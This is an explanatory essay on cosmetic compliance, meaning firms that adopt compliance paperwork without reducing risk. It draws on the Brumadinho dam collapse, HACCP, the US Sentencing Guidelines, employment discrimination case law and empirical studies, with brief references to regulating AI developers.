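# Cosmetic compliance when regulators can check only processes and paperwork

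## What is cosmetic compliance, and why do regulators end up checking paperwork?

Cosmetic compliance means adopting the structures a regulator looks for, such as plans, officers, audits and reports, without reducing the conduct or risk they are meant to control. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec used the phrase in 2003 for corporate compliance programmes that serve mainly as window dressing. The problem can arise wherever a regulator cannot observe the harm directly and has to judge a firm by its documents, as in food safety, chemical manufacturing, mining and now AI development.

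On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at Vale's Córrego do Feijão mine in Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. Four months earlier the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable. Mine operators must file such a declaration with Brazil's mining agency twice a year and must stop work without one, according to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). The declaration was based on a safety factor of 1.09, according to Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). A safety factor is the ratio of a structure's strength to the load pushing it towards failure, so 1.09 leaves a margin of nine per cent. A Munich court, where relatives and survivors are suing TÜV SÜD, wants a geotechnical expert to say whether that margin was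 enough.

The parties disagree about what went wrong. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) charged Vale with manipulating safety audits from 2016 onwards and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates. According to a summary of the complaint held by NYU Law, the SEC also alleged that Vale removed auditors who threatened its ability to get the declarations. Claims Journal's *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million Over U.S. Regulator Dam Safety* (2023) reported that Vale settled for $55.9 million without admitting or denying the charges. TÜV SÜD maintains that its subsidiary followed Brazilian rules, that the dam was stable when it issued the declarations, and that government inspectors raised no concerns two months before the collapse. The Munich court began hearing the company's engineers in December 2026 and will probably not rule before 2027. On either account, the mining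 agency held the required certificate for a dam that was about to fail.

### Three ways to write a rule

An agency that relies on a certificate often has no better option. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work.

Technology-based regulation intervenes at the stage when a firm acts and prescribes the means, for example by making every plant of a certain type install a particular pollution filter. Performance-based regulation sets a measured result, such as a ceiling on smokestack emissions, and lets the firm choose how to meet it. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage and requires a firm to study its own hazards, plan for them and, usually, carry out the plan. One typical US law, described in Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies* (2006),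 has since 1990 required managers of large chemical facilities to inventory their hazardous chemicals, work out scenarios for catastrophic accidents, and write and implement a prevention plan.

Food regulators use a similar scheme called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. A meat or fish processor maps its production line, chooses the points where it can stop contamination, sets its own limit at each point and keeps records to show that it stayed within those limits.

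According to Coglianese and Lazer, the kind of rule that suits a problem depends on how much it costs the government to measure the result and how similar firms are, both to each other and over time. Where measurement is cheap, a performance standard works and leaves firms free to find the least expensive method. Where firms run similar operations with stable technology, the government can work out one good method and prescribe it. Management-based regulation is most justified where neither condition holds, because the firm then knows far more than the regulator about what could go wrong and how to prevent it.

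Food processing fails both tests because processors vary widely and contamination is hard to detect in time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that even among fruit juice processors, no two use the same incoming materials or the same technique, or manufacture in identical facilities. Inspectors cannot detect bacteria on a carcass by looking at it and smelling it. A laboratory can, but a perishable product sometimes has to ship before the results come back. Chemical safety is even harder to measure, because nobody has devised a laboratory test for safe handling and accidents are rare.

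### What a clean record can prove

Rarity defeats measurement in a way that simple arithmetic makes plain. Suppose that a catastrophe has the same probability p in every year and that the years are independent. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, because any higher risk would make such a long quiet spell very surprising. It solves

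(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

If five AI developers are each observed for four years and none causes a catastrophe, the record covers 20 developer-years. The 95% upper bound on each developer's annual risk is then 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. (The shortcut 3/n gives 15%.) A risk that high would be intolerable, because the five together would have a better than even chance of at least one catastrophe every year. Yet 20 developer-years without a catastrophe cannot rule it out at 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 catastrophe-free developer-years, or sixty years of observing the same five firms.

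A record without catastrophes also does little to distinguish careful firms from careless ones. A developer with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe has a 96% chance of getting through four years without one, and a developer with a 10% yearly risk still has a 66% chance.

Both assumptions make the regulator's evidence look stronger than it is. Developers that copy each other's methods share each other's mistakes, so their years of operation are not independent, and experience with last year's technology may reveal little about this year's. A larger industry helps only in part. The federal rule on chemical process safety covered more than 25,000 US facilities when Coglianese and Lazer wrote. One year without a disaster at any of them would put the bound near 0.012% per facility, but that is an average, and a regulator could not use it to identify a plant where nobody has opened the safety plan.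 Near misses happen more often and so provide more information, but regulators commonly learn of them from the firm's own records, which are also paperwork.

### What the inspector sees instead

In the early years of HACCP, the FDA could visit each fish processor only once a year to check its management, and the inspector looked at a single product line. Coglianese and Lazer report that the line was not running during about half of these visits, so the inspector could only review documents.

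Regulators can have inspectors on site and still be unable to judge whether a company's safety plan is sound. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) kept staff in every meat and poultry plant it oversaw. They could check whether a plant was following its plan, but they generally lacked the expertise to judge the quality of its hazard analysis. When the USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 of them, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete. The 47 made up less than 1% of all plants and may not have been typical, but their faults had persisted even though government inspectors were continuously present.

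A regulator hands the job to the firm because the firm can spot hazards that an outsider would miss. This creates a harder problem, because the firm can leave those same hazards out of its plan with the least risk of being caught, and it has more reason to do so when they would be expensive to fix.

Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's choice in two stages: whether to plan, and whether to carry out the plan. The firm weighs the cost of planning, the payoff from carrying out the plan (which may be negative), and the penalties it expects for not planning or for planning and then doing nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that planning costs $100,000 and acting on the plan would lose the firm $1 million. The expected penalty is $500,000 for having no plan, but only $50,000 for having one and not carrying it out, because inspectors rarely find out. Full compliance then costs $1.1 million,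 open defiance costs $500,000, and writing a plan without acting on it costs $150,000. A regulator that can check only the planning should therefore expect to receive plans, whether or not firms carry them out. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common situation is probably one in which a firm wants neither to plan nor to implement.

Regulators often bring in outsiders to narrow the gap. An audit checks whether a firm's records and practices meet a stated standard, and is carried out by the firm's own staff or by an outside body. Certification is an outside body's written statement, normally made after an audit, that the firm met the standard. Firms commonly have an environmental management system (EMS) certified, which is a documented cycle of environmental policy, planning, operation, checking and review. The best-known EMS standard is ISO 14001. In 1999, Ford told its main suppliers that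 they would have to adopt management practices meeting that standard, but it did not require any level of environmental performance. Regulators also receive safety cases as documents. These are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Outside auditors add expertise and save the government money. But the regulator then has to check the auditors' work as well as the firm's, and an auditor has some reason to be lenient when the firm chooses and pays it.

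Even an honest certificate describes the firm on the day of the audit. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers, three weeks after the Italian company RINA had issued the factory a workplace-standards certificate (Zaheer 2012, *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*). RINA replied that the factory had complied when its auditors visited about two months before the fire, but no longer did when the fire broke out. A Pakistani court later treated the fire as arson, but Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* argues that the certificate had left both the owners and their main customer with no incentive to make the building safer.

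### Decoupling and the three gaps

Well before regulators began to rely on management plans, sociologists had described how paperwork can be separated from the work itself. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, called this decoupling. They argued that organisations build formal structures, which their daily work often ignores, to gain legitimacy. Courts, governments, professions and the public expect a proper organisation to have certain departments, policies and procedures, and an organisation that has them finds it easier to win support and survive, whether or not they improve its work. But general rules fit particular jobs badly. Enforcing every rule would disrupt the work, and measuring the results closely would expose the mismatch, so the organisation keeps the structure, lets daily work depart from it and inspects only lightly.

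They expected it most where outsiders find the product hard to judge. Customers and governments can test a car more easily than they can show that a high-school graduate was poorly educated. Hard-to-judge results are also one of the two conditions under which Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based regulation. Regulators therefore tend to rely on plans and procedures in the industries where these are most likely to differ from the work actually done.

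Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation does not do what its policy requires. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the policy, but doing so contributes little to the goal. They argue that means–ends decoupling is now the more common and consequential kind, and that it diverts resources from core goals as organisations build ever more systems to monitor work whose effects nobody can see. They base this conclusion on a critical review of earlier research, so it is better read as an interpretation than as a measured rate.

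When judging a firm's safety documents, it helps to add an earlier gap, where the policy never commits the firm to anything. A restaurant refrigerator can illustrate all three gaps.

- In an adoption gap, the document does not bind. The restaurant's hygiene policy asks staff to check the refrigerator's temperature "where practical", and a cook who never checks it has broken no rule.
- In a practice gap, the document binds but the firm does not follow it. The policy requires a reading every morning, and the cook fills in the whole week's log on Friday afternoon.
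- In an outcome gap, the firm follows the document and the risk stays where it was. The cook takes an honest reading every morning from a thermometer beside the cooling vent, while the fish sits in the warm corner by the door.

Each gap calls for a different check. A careful reader can find an adoption gap from documents alone. Finding a practice gap takes observation, or records that the firm could not easily have made up. Finding an outcome gap takes evidence about whether the prescribed steps work, and a short record without accidents cannot supply that evidence for rare catastrophes. The competing accounts in the Brumadinho dispute imply different gaps. If the SEC's allegations are right, Vale had a practice gap, because it corrupted the audits. If TÜV SÜD is right that its engineers followed the rules, the gap was one of outcome, because following the rules did not keep the dam standing.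 The mining agency would have seen the same certificate in either case.

Any of these gaps can arise without an intention to deceive. Meyer and Rowan thought that people inside decoupled organisations mostly act in good faith and often try hard to make things work informally. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the separation was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned, and a regulator that looks only for deliberate deception will miss the unplanned cases.

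Paperwork can also alert a firm to risks it had not noticed. In 1986 Congress required US firms to report their releases of toxic substances publicly. Coglianese and Nash recount that some managers were shocked to find their companies at or near the top of the list of polluters, and that their firms set goals, trained staff and began to monitor emissions. A 1989 Massachusetts law requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but does not require them to follow those plans. About 80% of the facilities in one survey nonetheless reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The facilities reported this themselves, but the result makes sense where planning reveals savings that a firm had never had reason to look for.

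HACCP also had encouraging results, despite its incomplete hazard analyses. After the rule took effect, the share of meat and poultry samples containing Salmonella fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that such before-and-after figures do not control for other changes. If the rule caused even part of the fall, some fairly poor plans were still useful.

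## Why would a firm adopt a compliance structure that does not work?

A compliance programme can reduce a firm's punishment without reducing its misconduct, and a firm that knows this may adopt one solely for the lighter punishment. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, made this argument about US law on corporate crime, securities and employment discrimination. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm writes a plan it will not carry out because having no plan would cost it more. In Krawiec's account, the firm also benefits because courts and prosecutors treat it more leniently for the violation itself.

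By 2003, US courts and agencies in many fields were reducing or cancelling a firm's liability if it could show an "effective" compliance programme. The visible parts of a programme are easy to copy, since any firm can draft a conduct code, run a training course and open a hotline. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether those parts change what employees do, especially after a violation. A firm that profits from a violation can therefore copy the visible parts, carry on as before and face a lighter penalty if it is caught. Investors and customers may also think better of the firm and so punish it less.

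Krawiec gives two reasons why a firm might want a compliance programme that does not prevent violations. A violation may be profitable for the firm because penalties are too low or the authorities miss too many cases. Or it may benefit managers at the firm's expense, for example when they receive their bonuses years before the fine, which the shareholders bear.

Krawiec predicts too little deterrence, and also waste at honest firms. An honest firm may already have leaders committed to obeying the law and a pay system that doesn't reward cheating. But any large firm will have a violation sooner or later, and a court may then treat it harshly if it lacks the compliance structure its competitors have. So it buys one too, whether or not that prevents violations. One estimate she cites put US companies' spending on diversity training at $200 million to $300 million a year, with mixed results.

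She thinks that most managers sincerely want to prevent violations and that some use their programmes to do so. But she worries that the legal system gives large rewards for programmes when, on her reading of the studies, there is little evidence that they deter misconduct.

### How the Sentencing Guidelines reward a programme

The US Sentencing Commission wrote the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges have used since November 1991 to set fines for organisations convicted of federal crimes.

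Krawiec traces the template to the defence industry. In the mid-1980s a whistleblower revealed fraud, overbilling and kickbacks among military contractors, and 55 of them agreed to adopt ethics codes and appoint ethics officers, largely to keep regulators away. Their representatives later testified before the Commission, whose early drafts offered no reduction in fines for compliance programmes. The Commission first considered basing fines on the organisation's culpability, or on the harm done and the likelihood of detection, but found both schemes unworkable. Business groups lobbied hard for a discount instead, and some people in the industry called the result "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991".

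The Commission's own staff give a more favorable history in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022). They write that the Commission hoped firms would see a strong financial reason to police themselves, and would come forward quickly when a crime occurred anyway. Congress had worried that small fines let white-collar criminals treat punishment as a cost of doing business.

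Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a judge finds the bottom and top of a firm's fine range by multiplying a base fine by two multipliers, which depend on the firm's culpability score. The base fine is normally a figure from a table, the firm's gain from the crime or the loss it caused, whichever is largest. The culpability score starts at five points. It rises if senior people took part in or tolerated the crime, or if the firm had a record of similar misconduct, violated an order or obstructed justice. It falls by three points if the firm had an effective compliance programme, and by five if the firm reported the crime before the government began to investigate, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility.

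With a base fine of $10 million, a firm with a score of five faces a fine of $10 million to $20 million, because the multipliers at that score are 1 and 2. Credit for a compliance programme lowers the score to two, where the multipliers are 0.4 and 0.8 and the range is $4 million to $8 million. A firm that also reports its crime drops to the lowest band, where multipliers of 0.05 and 0.2 give a range of $500,000 to $2 million. The often-quoted discount of up to 95% is the fall from $10 million to $500,000. A programme on its own cuts the fine by up to 60%, and a firm generally loses that reduction if it was slow to report the offence or if senior managers took part.

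A firm can document most of the minimum requirements that Krawiec describes for an effective programme. The firm needs a written code, training on it, monitoring and audits, a way for employees to report violations without reprisal, and a senior person in charge. In 2004 the Commission added that the organisation must promote a culture of ethical conduct, which is much harder to document.

The Guidelines also told judges that failing to prevent the crime before the court did not, by itself, make a programme ineffective. This is fair, because no programme prevents every crime, but it removes the most obvious evidence against a cosmetic one. Every programme considered at sentencing has failed at least once, so the judge has to examine a programme's parts to tell whether it was good but unlucky or bad.

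Judges have hardly ever given the credit. Grilli and colleagues count 11 recipients among 4,946 organisations sentenced over thirty years. 89.6% of the organisations had no compliance programme, and only 1.5% received the five-point reduction for reporting themselves. The credit seems too rare to tempt many firms.

Krawiec answered this objection in 2003, when the count was two organisations between 1994 and 2001. She argued that the organisations that reach sentencing are mostly small, cannot afford a programme and often have senior managers who were involved in the offence. Large companies usually negotiate a civil settlement or a plea agreement, where their programmes count in their favour. The Justice Department also considered compliance efforts when deciding whether to charge a firm. The later figures fit her account, since 70.4% of the sentenced organisations had fewer than 50 employees.

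Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of an effective programme may contribute to criminal prosecutions, but the same numbers would appear if prosecutors spared firms with impressive-looking programmes, whether or not the programmes worked. And if the discount mostly operates in private negotiations, the Guidelines don't show its actual size, so 95% is best treated as an upper limit.

### When does a copy pay?

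A small model, with invented figures and not taken from Krawiec, illustrates the effect of the discount. A firm can gain B by breaking a rule. The authorities catch the violation with probability p and impose a sanction F. A working programme costs C and, by assumption, prevents the violation. A copied programme costs a smaller amount c, has the same visible parts and prevents nothing. When the authorities catch a firm that has a programme, they forgive a share m of the sanction unless they recognise the programme as a copy, which they do with probability q.

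The firm's expected payoffs are:

- No programme: B − pF
- Working programme: −C
- Copied programme: B − c − pF[1 − m(1 − q)]

The term m(1 − q) is the average share of the sanction that a copy saves the firm. Let B = 10, C = 4, c = 1, p = 0.2 and F = 80, so the expected sanction before any discount is 16.

| Treatment of a visible programme | No programme | Working programme | Copied programme |
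|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | −6 | −4 | −7 |
| 60% discount, copies never recognised | −6 | −4 | 2.6 |
| 95% discount, copies never recognised | −6 | −4 | 8.2 |
| 95% discount, half of copies recognised | −6 | −4 | 0.6 |
| 95% discount, nine in ten copies recognised | −6 | −4 | −5.5 |

Without a discount the working programme is the best choice. With a 95% discount and no ability to recognise copies, the copy is far better, and it stays ahead until q reaches about 0.80. At a 60% discount the authorities still need to recognise about 69% of copies. In general, the copy beats the working programme whenever

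m(1 − q) > 1 − (B + C − c)/(pF),

and with these figures the right-hand side is 0.1875. An average discount of about 19% is enough to tip the firm into copying.

Better detection of violations doesn't solve the problem if the authorities cannot recognise copies. If they caught every violation (p = 1), a firm with no programme would lose 70, but a firm with an unrecognised copy and a 95% discount would still gain 5. Punishing firms for copies helps more. If the authorities doubled the sanction on every copy they recognised, they would need to recognise only about 39% of copies to make the working programme the better choice for the firm.

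Krawiec's prediction about honest firms follows from the same arithmetic. A firm with excellent managers but none of the usual paperwork might still have a 30% chance of a violation, which makes its expected sanction 0.3 × 16, or 4.8. If it buys the visible parts for 1 and qualifies for the 95% discount, its expected sanction falls to 0.24. The firm spends 1 to save 4.56 without changing its conduct.

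A firm that breaks the rule on purpose should lose the credit under the Guidelines, since its senior managers are involved. But those managers may never have to order anyone to break it. Krawiec points to "rogue trader" cases, in which a bank blames a single employee and uses its compliance programme to present itself as the victim. She has argued that managers of financial firms may deliberately foster a culture that encourages such trading, because the same culture produces more profitable traders. Barings claimed in 1995 that it had not known about the account that ruined it. Inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance minister replied that, if this was true, key managers had probably been grossly negligent or wilfully blind. A court that had only the bank's written controls would have had trouble reaching that conclusion.

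### Who decides what counts as compliance?

In the model, the authorities decide for themselves what a good programme looks like. Krawiec argues that in reality they take much of that idea from the firms they regulate and those firms' advisers.

She borrows from the economics of incomplete contracts. A contract is incomplete when it does not settle what should happen in every situation. The parties cannot foresee everything, and writing it all down would cost too much even if they could. Some terms also depend on facts that the parties can see but cannot prove to a court, such as how hard one of them is working. When a gap matters, the parties have to bargain again, and whoever is in the stronger position can take more of the benefit.

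Statutes have gaps for the same reasons, and legislators sometimes leave them on purpose so that a court or agency will take the blame for a controversial decision. Like effort under a contract, the sincerity of a compliance programme is hard for a judge to verify, even though people inside the firm have a fair idea of whether anyone takes the programme seriously.

Krawiec describes four phases in filling these gaps, though she warns that real cases are messier. First, a legislature passes a vague law. Firms, lawyers, consultants and personnel managers then work out what it requires. Their interpretation spreads through conferences, newsletters and trade journals until most firms follow it. Finally, a court has to decide whether a firm did enough, and because it has limited time and expertise, it compares the firm with the rest of the industry.

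The advisers matter because executives rarely read new laws themselves. Advisers earn more when the legal risk looks large and the remedy is work they sell, such as drafting manuals or running courses. Krawiec accepts that much of their exaggeration of the risk is unconscious, since people tend to believe what suits them when the facts are ambiguous. She cites a study showing that personnel journals wrote of an explosion in wrongful-dismissal lawsuits. A RAND study from the same period put the annual cost of jury trials in such cases at $2.56 per worker.

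Managers would rather interpret a ban on discrimination as requiring an equal-opportunity policy and a training course than as requiring changes in whom they hire. Advisers can sell policies and courses, so they and the managers quickly agree on this interpretation. Groups that represent the public seldom take part in these discussions.

This explanation holds even if judges are honest and regulators are independent of the industry. The process can also have good results. Krawiec mentions research showing that Silicon Valley lawyers developed useful norms for venture capital, many of which later spread nationwide.

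### From trade-journal advice to Supreme Court doctrine

Employment law is her main example. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work, but it does not define discrimination or specify how an employer can show that it has not discriminated. Employers' advisers soon recommended internal grievance procedures, which let employees complain to the company itself.

The sociologists Lauren Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger studied what personnel, management and legal journals published about internal grievance procedures between 1964 and 1989. According to Krawiec's account of their 1999 study, the articles contained two claims: that employees with an internal procedure would take fewer complaints to outside agencies and courts, and that courts would look favourably on employers that had one. Neither claim had much basis. The procedures made almost no difference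 to the number of outside complaints, and courts decided nearly all discrimination cases under vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for its staff's wrongdoing whatever precautions it took. Before 1986, employers had raised a grievance procedure as a defence in only 13 cases. Courts showed some willingness to consider it in six of those, but none of the articles cited any of them.

Employers adopted the procedures anyway, starting with those most exposed to legal scrutiny, such as federal contractors and universities. The Supreme Court later gave the advice some legal support in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), which recognised claims for a hostile working environment and suggested that a well-designed grievance procedure might protect an employer. The bank's own procedure did not protect it, because it apparently required an employee to complain first to her supervisor,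 who was the alleged harasser.

Edelman and her co-authors found 116 later cases in which an employer raised the defence. In 91% of them the court indicated that a well-structured procedure could shield an employer, and in 36% the employer's procedure did so. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), the Court set out a formal defence for employers sued over harassment by supervisors. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it offered.

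The Supreme Court never said that a policy was enough on its own, but some lower courts came close to saying so. In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld the defence for a Tennessee state agency that had an anti-harassment policy, a complaint procedure the employee had not used and a two-hour training session. In 2000 another appeals court held that the supermarket chain Publix did not know about the harassment of an employee because she had complained informally to three managers instead of using the official channels. A third court ruled that an employer without a specific harassment policy could never show reasonable care, whatever else it did.

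Employees may have good reasons to avoid an official complaint procedure, including fear of retaliation. Surveys cited by Krawiec found that 2% to 15% of harassment victims use one. A procedure that most victims avoid can still help the employer win cases, because a victim's failure to use it is one of the two parts of the defence.

Grievance procedures may nonetheless do some good. Internal complaints rose at employers with these procedures, probably because employees felt more able to speak up. Researchers could not tell whether the procedures reduced discrimination, because they can count complaints but not discrimination.

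### What the study of judicial deference found

In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues (2011) studied when judges go from mentioning a firm's structures to treating them as compliance itself. They analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. In their terms, a judge defers to an anti-discrimination policy or grievance procedure by inferring from its presence that the employer did not discriminate, without seriously examining whether it works.

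Judges deferred to these structures more over the period. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs had little clout, and when the legal theory required a ruling on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motive. Judges therefore relied on structures most when they were least able to check what lay behind them, which in the model is where q is low. Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that organisations help to create the content of the law that is supposed to govern them.

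In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used statistical models on a representative sample of judicial opinions and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on the employer's compliance structures. This is not independent confirmation, because the two articles use the same data set.

The study also leaves open whether judges rejected claims because of the employer's policy. A judge who already thinks a claim is weak may cite the policy as a convenient reason to reject it. Krawiec similarly suggests that judges who believe most discrimination suits lack merit may be readier to accept a symbolic effort. The sample is also selective, because written opinions leave out disputes that the parties settled. The study supports the claim that judges increasingly accepted structures as evidence of fair treatment, but it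 can't establish how many of those employers had discriminated.

A structure adopted for symbolic reasons is not necessarily useless. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law*, lists as an open question under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective. For example, an employer might create a grievance office to satisfy its lawyers and then hire someone who takes the job seriously.

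### Why not abolish the discount?

If a discount for compliance programmes encourages firms to adopt cosmetic ones, the authorities could stop offering it and hold firms fully liable for their employees' misconduct. In the first version of the model, this works perfectly because a firm that cannot get a discount chooses the working programme. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) shows why it can fail in practice. The paper compares strict vicarious liability with regimes that reduce a firm's liability if it has a compliance programme or reports wrongdoing to the government.

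A real compliance programme prevents some violations and uncovers others, whereas in the model a working programme prevents them all. Its audits and hotlines produce records of wrongdoing that the authorities might otherwise never have found. Under strict liability, a firm that monitors its staff is therefore collecting evidence against itself, and if the extra detection outweighs the prevention, it may do better not to monitor them.

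Another invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that employees break a rule for their own benefit and the firm gains nothing. Without monitoring, the authorities catch the violation with probability 0.2 and impose a sanction of 80, for an expected cost of 16. Monitoring costs 4 and prevents a quarter of violations, but it raises the authorities' chance of detecting the rest to 0.6. The expected sanction becomes 0.75 × 0.6 × 80, or 36, and adding the cost of monitoring brings the firm's total expected cost to 40, up from 16.

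Leniency can reverse this. With a 95% discount, the monitoring firm expects to pay 1.8 in sanctions and 4 for the programme. The total of 5.8 is far less than doing nothing would cost. If the authorities never recognise copies, a copied programme that costs 1 is still cheaper, with a total expected cost of 1.8. But real monitoring becomes the best choice once the authorities recognise about 26% of copies, compared with 80% in the earlier example.

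A cosmetic compliance programme is much more attractive to a firm when it also lets the firm keep the profits of the violation. Reducing penalties for firms with compliance programmes is therefore least risky where employees cheat without the firm's knowledge, and most risky where the violation saves the firm money, as when it skips an expensive safety measure. Leniency may be justified for the first kind of misconduct but not the second.

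Arlen and Kraakman's argument also supports reducing a sanction, but not necessarily cancelling it. A firm that pays nothing once it has a good programme has no further reason to limit how much risky business it does. If some liability remains, the firm pays for part of the harm its programme fails to prevent.

Krawiec returned to the question in *Organizational Misconduct* (2005), arguing that any regime that bases liability on compliance programmes is likely to fail because courts and agencies lack information about whether the programmes work. This means that leniency rewards real monitoring only if someone can recognise it, which limits Arlen and Kraakman's point about self-incrimination without refuting it. Who is right therefore depends largely on the size of q.

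A discount for reporting a violation is easier for the authorities to apply than one for having a programme, because they can easily tell whether a firm came to them before they began to investigate. A report is also harder to fake than a culture. The Guidelines give more points for reporting than for having a programme. With the earlier figures, a firm that has discovered a violation expects to pay 16 if it keeps quiet and has no programme to show. If it reports and gets a 95% discount, it pays 4 for certain, so it should report.

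A large discount for a programme that exists only on paper can remove the firm's incentive to report. If a copied programme alone earned the firm 95% off, and the authorities never recognised it as a copy, silence would have an expected cost of 0.8 and the firm would not report. At 60% off, silence would cost 6.4 and reporting would again be cheaper. The Guidelines' rule that a firm can lose its programme credit by delaying a report also guards against this, but only if the authorities can find out when the firm first knew of the violation.

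## Do corporate compliance programmes reduce misconduct?

Some corporate compliance programmes appear to reduce misconduct, but not by much. Coglianese and Nash (2021), in *Compliance Management Systems*, reviewed the research on the checklist-like systems that firms use to track their legal duties in fields such as environmental protection, workplace safety, finance and aviation. They found that firms with certain types of system had fewer violations and managed risk better, but they called the effects "rather modest". Krawiec had interpreted earlier studies more pessimistically.

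Researchers can seldom observe misconduct directly, so these conclusions depend heavily on what each study counted.

### Why a record of violations can mislead

A count of violations includes only the ones that somebody found. Compliance programmes are meant partly to find violations, so a good programme can raise the count while misconduct falls.

Suppose a firm's employees commit 100 violations a year and the authorities learn of 10% of them. A new programme prevents 30 violations, but its audits and hotline double the share the authorities learn of to 20%. Recorded violations then rise from 10 to 14, even though actual violations fall from 100 to 70. In general, if a programme prevents a share r of violations and multiplies the detection rate by k, it multiplies the recorded count by k(1 − r), so the count rises whenever k is greater than 1/(1 − r). When r is 30%, a 43% increase in the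 detection rate is enough to keep the recorded count from falling.

The error can also make a bad programme look effective. If training only teaches employees to keep incriminating matters out of their emails, it might halve detection without preventing any misconduct, and the firm would have half as many recorded violations.

Official enforcement records can miss most misconduct. Parker and Nielsen (2006), in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, studied how large Australian businesses implemented compliance systems for competition and consumer protection law. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces that law, received 48,724 complaints and inquiries in 2003–04, investigated 634 of them and took 20 to court.

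In *How Can We Tell Whether Compliance Programs Work?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), Benjamin van Rooij and Melissa Rorie describe further distortions. A business may tidy up before an inspection. Firms that report their own violations are unlikely to report the serious ones, and customers overcharged under a price-fixing agreement often don't know it. Many firms instead record how many training sessions they held or how much they spent on safety equipment, which measures their investment in compliance rather than their conduct. Soltes notes in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2018) that firms' own managers, like prosecutors, struggle to work out what spending on compliance achieves.

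As a partial remedy, van Rooij and Rorie recommend that researchers watch people at work and interview them at length, which can reveal behaviour that is never officially reported.

Firms in trouble are also more likely to adopt a programme. Suppose that, without a programme, 100 troubled firms would each commit 10 violations a year and 100 other firms would each commit 2. Eighty of the troubled firms and 20 of the others adopt a programme that prevents a quarter of their violations. Firms with a programme will then average 6.3 violations a year and firms without one will average 3.6, even though the programme reduces violations at every firm that adopts it.

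Australian lawyers told Parker and Nielsen that most of their corporate clients asked for a new or better programme only after the ACCC had begun to investigate them, partly to reduce the penalty. This can distort comparisons between firms with and without programmes. Comparing each firm with its own past avoids that problem, but a firm that adopts a programme after an unusually bad year would probably have had a better year next anyway.

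### What firms actually adopt

Researchers can more easily measure whether firms have adopted compliance programmes than what those programmes achieve. In the 1990s Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran surveyed 254 large US companies from the Fortune 1000. According to Parker and Nielsen, the survey found that the great majority had an ethics policy or code, but that firms varied widely in how far they had put it into practice. Because the survey measured adoption rather than misconduct, undetected violations could not distort its results, but it also could not show whether more thorough programmes worked better.

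In *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999), the same three researchers examined why programmes differ. Outside pressure had more influence on a programme's breadth, while managers' own commitment to ethics had more influence on whether it emphasised obeying rules or sharing values. A regulator impressed by a programme's breadth may therefore mostly be seeing the effect of outside pressure, including its own.

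Parker and Nielsen looked more closely at what firms had put in place by surveying 999 of the 2,500 largest Australian businesses, ranked by number of employees. They asked 21 yes-or-no questions about specific parts of a compliance system, keeping the questions factual to leave less room for flattering answers. They then sorted the parts into four groups with the help of factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups answers that tend to go together.

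| Part of the system | Examples, with the share of firms that had them | Average share of the group in place |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints handling | Defined system for customer complaints, 91%; hotline for complaints about compliance, 13% | 57% |
| Communication and training | Written compliance policy, 45%; substantial training for new employees, 28% | 31% |
| Management accountability and whistleblowing | Written policy to protect whistleblowers, 43%; systematic outside audits for breaches, 17% | 30% |
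| Performance measurement and discipline | Compliance indicators in the corporate plan, 20%; an employee disciplined in the past five years, 12% | 13% |

Nearly half of the firms had no more than a quarter of the parts of a compliance programme, and only 6.3% had more than three-quarters. Parker and Nielsen called the overall picture "partial, symbolic and half-hearted". The most common parts were for handling complaints, which any business with customers would want anyway. Of the other parts, the most common was a written policy, which is also the cheapest.

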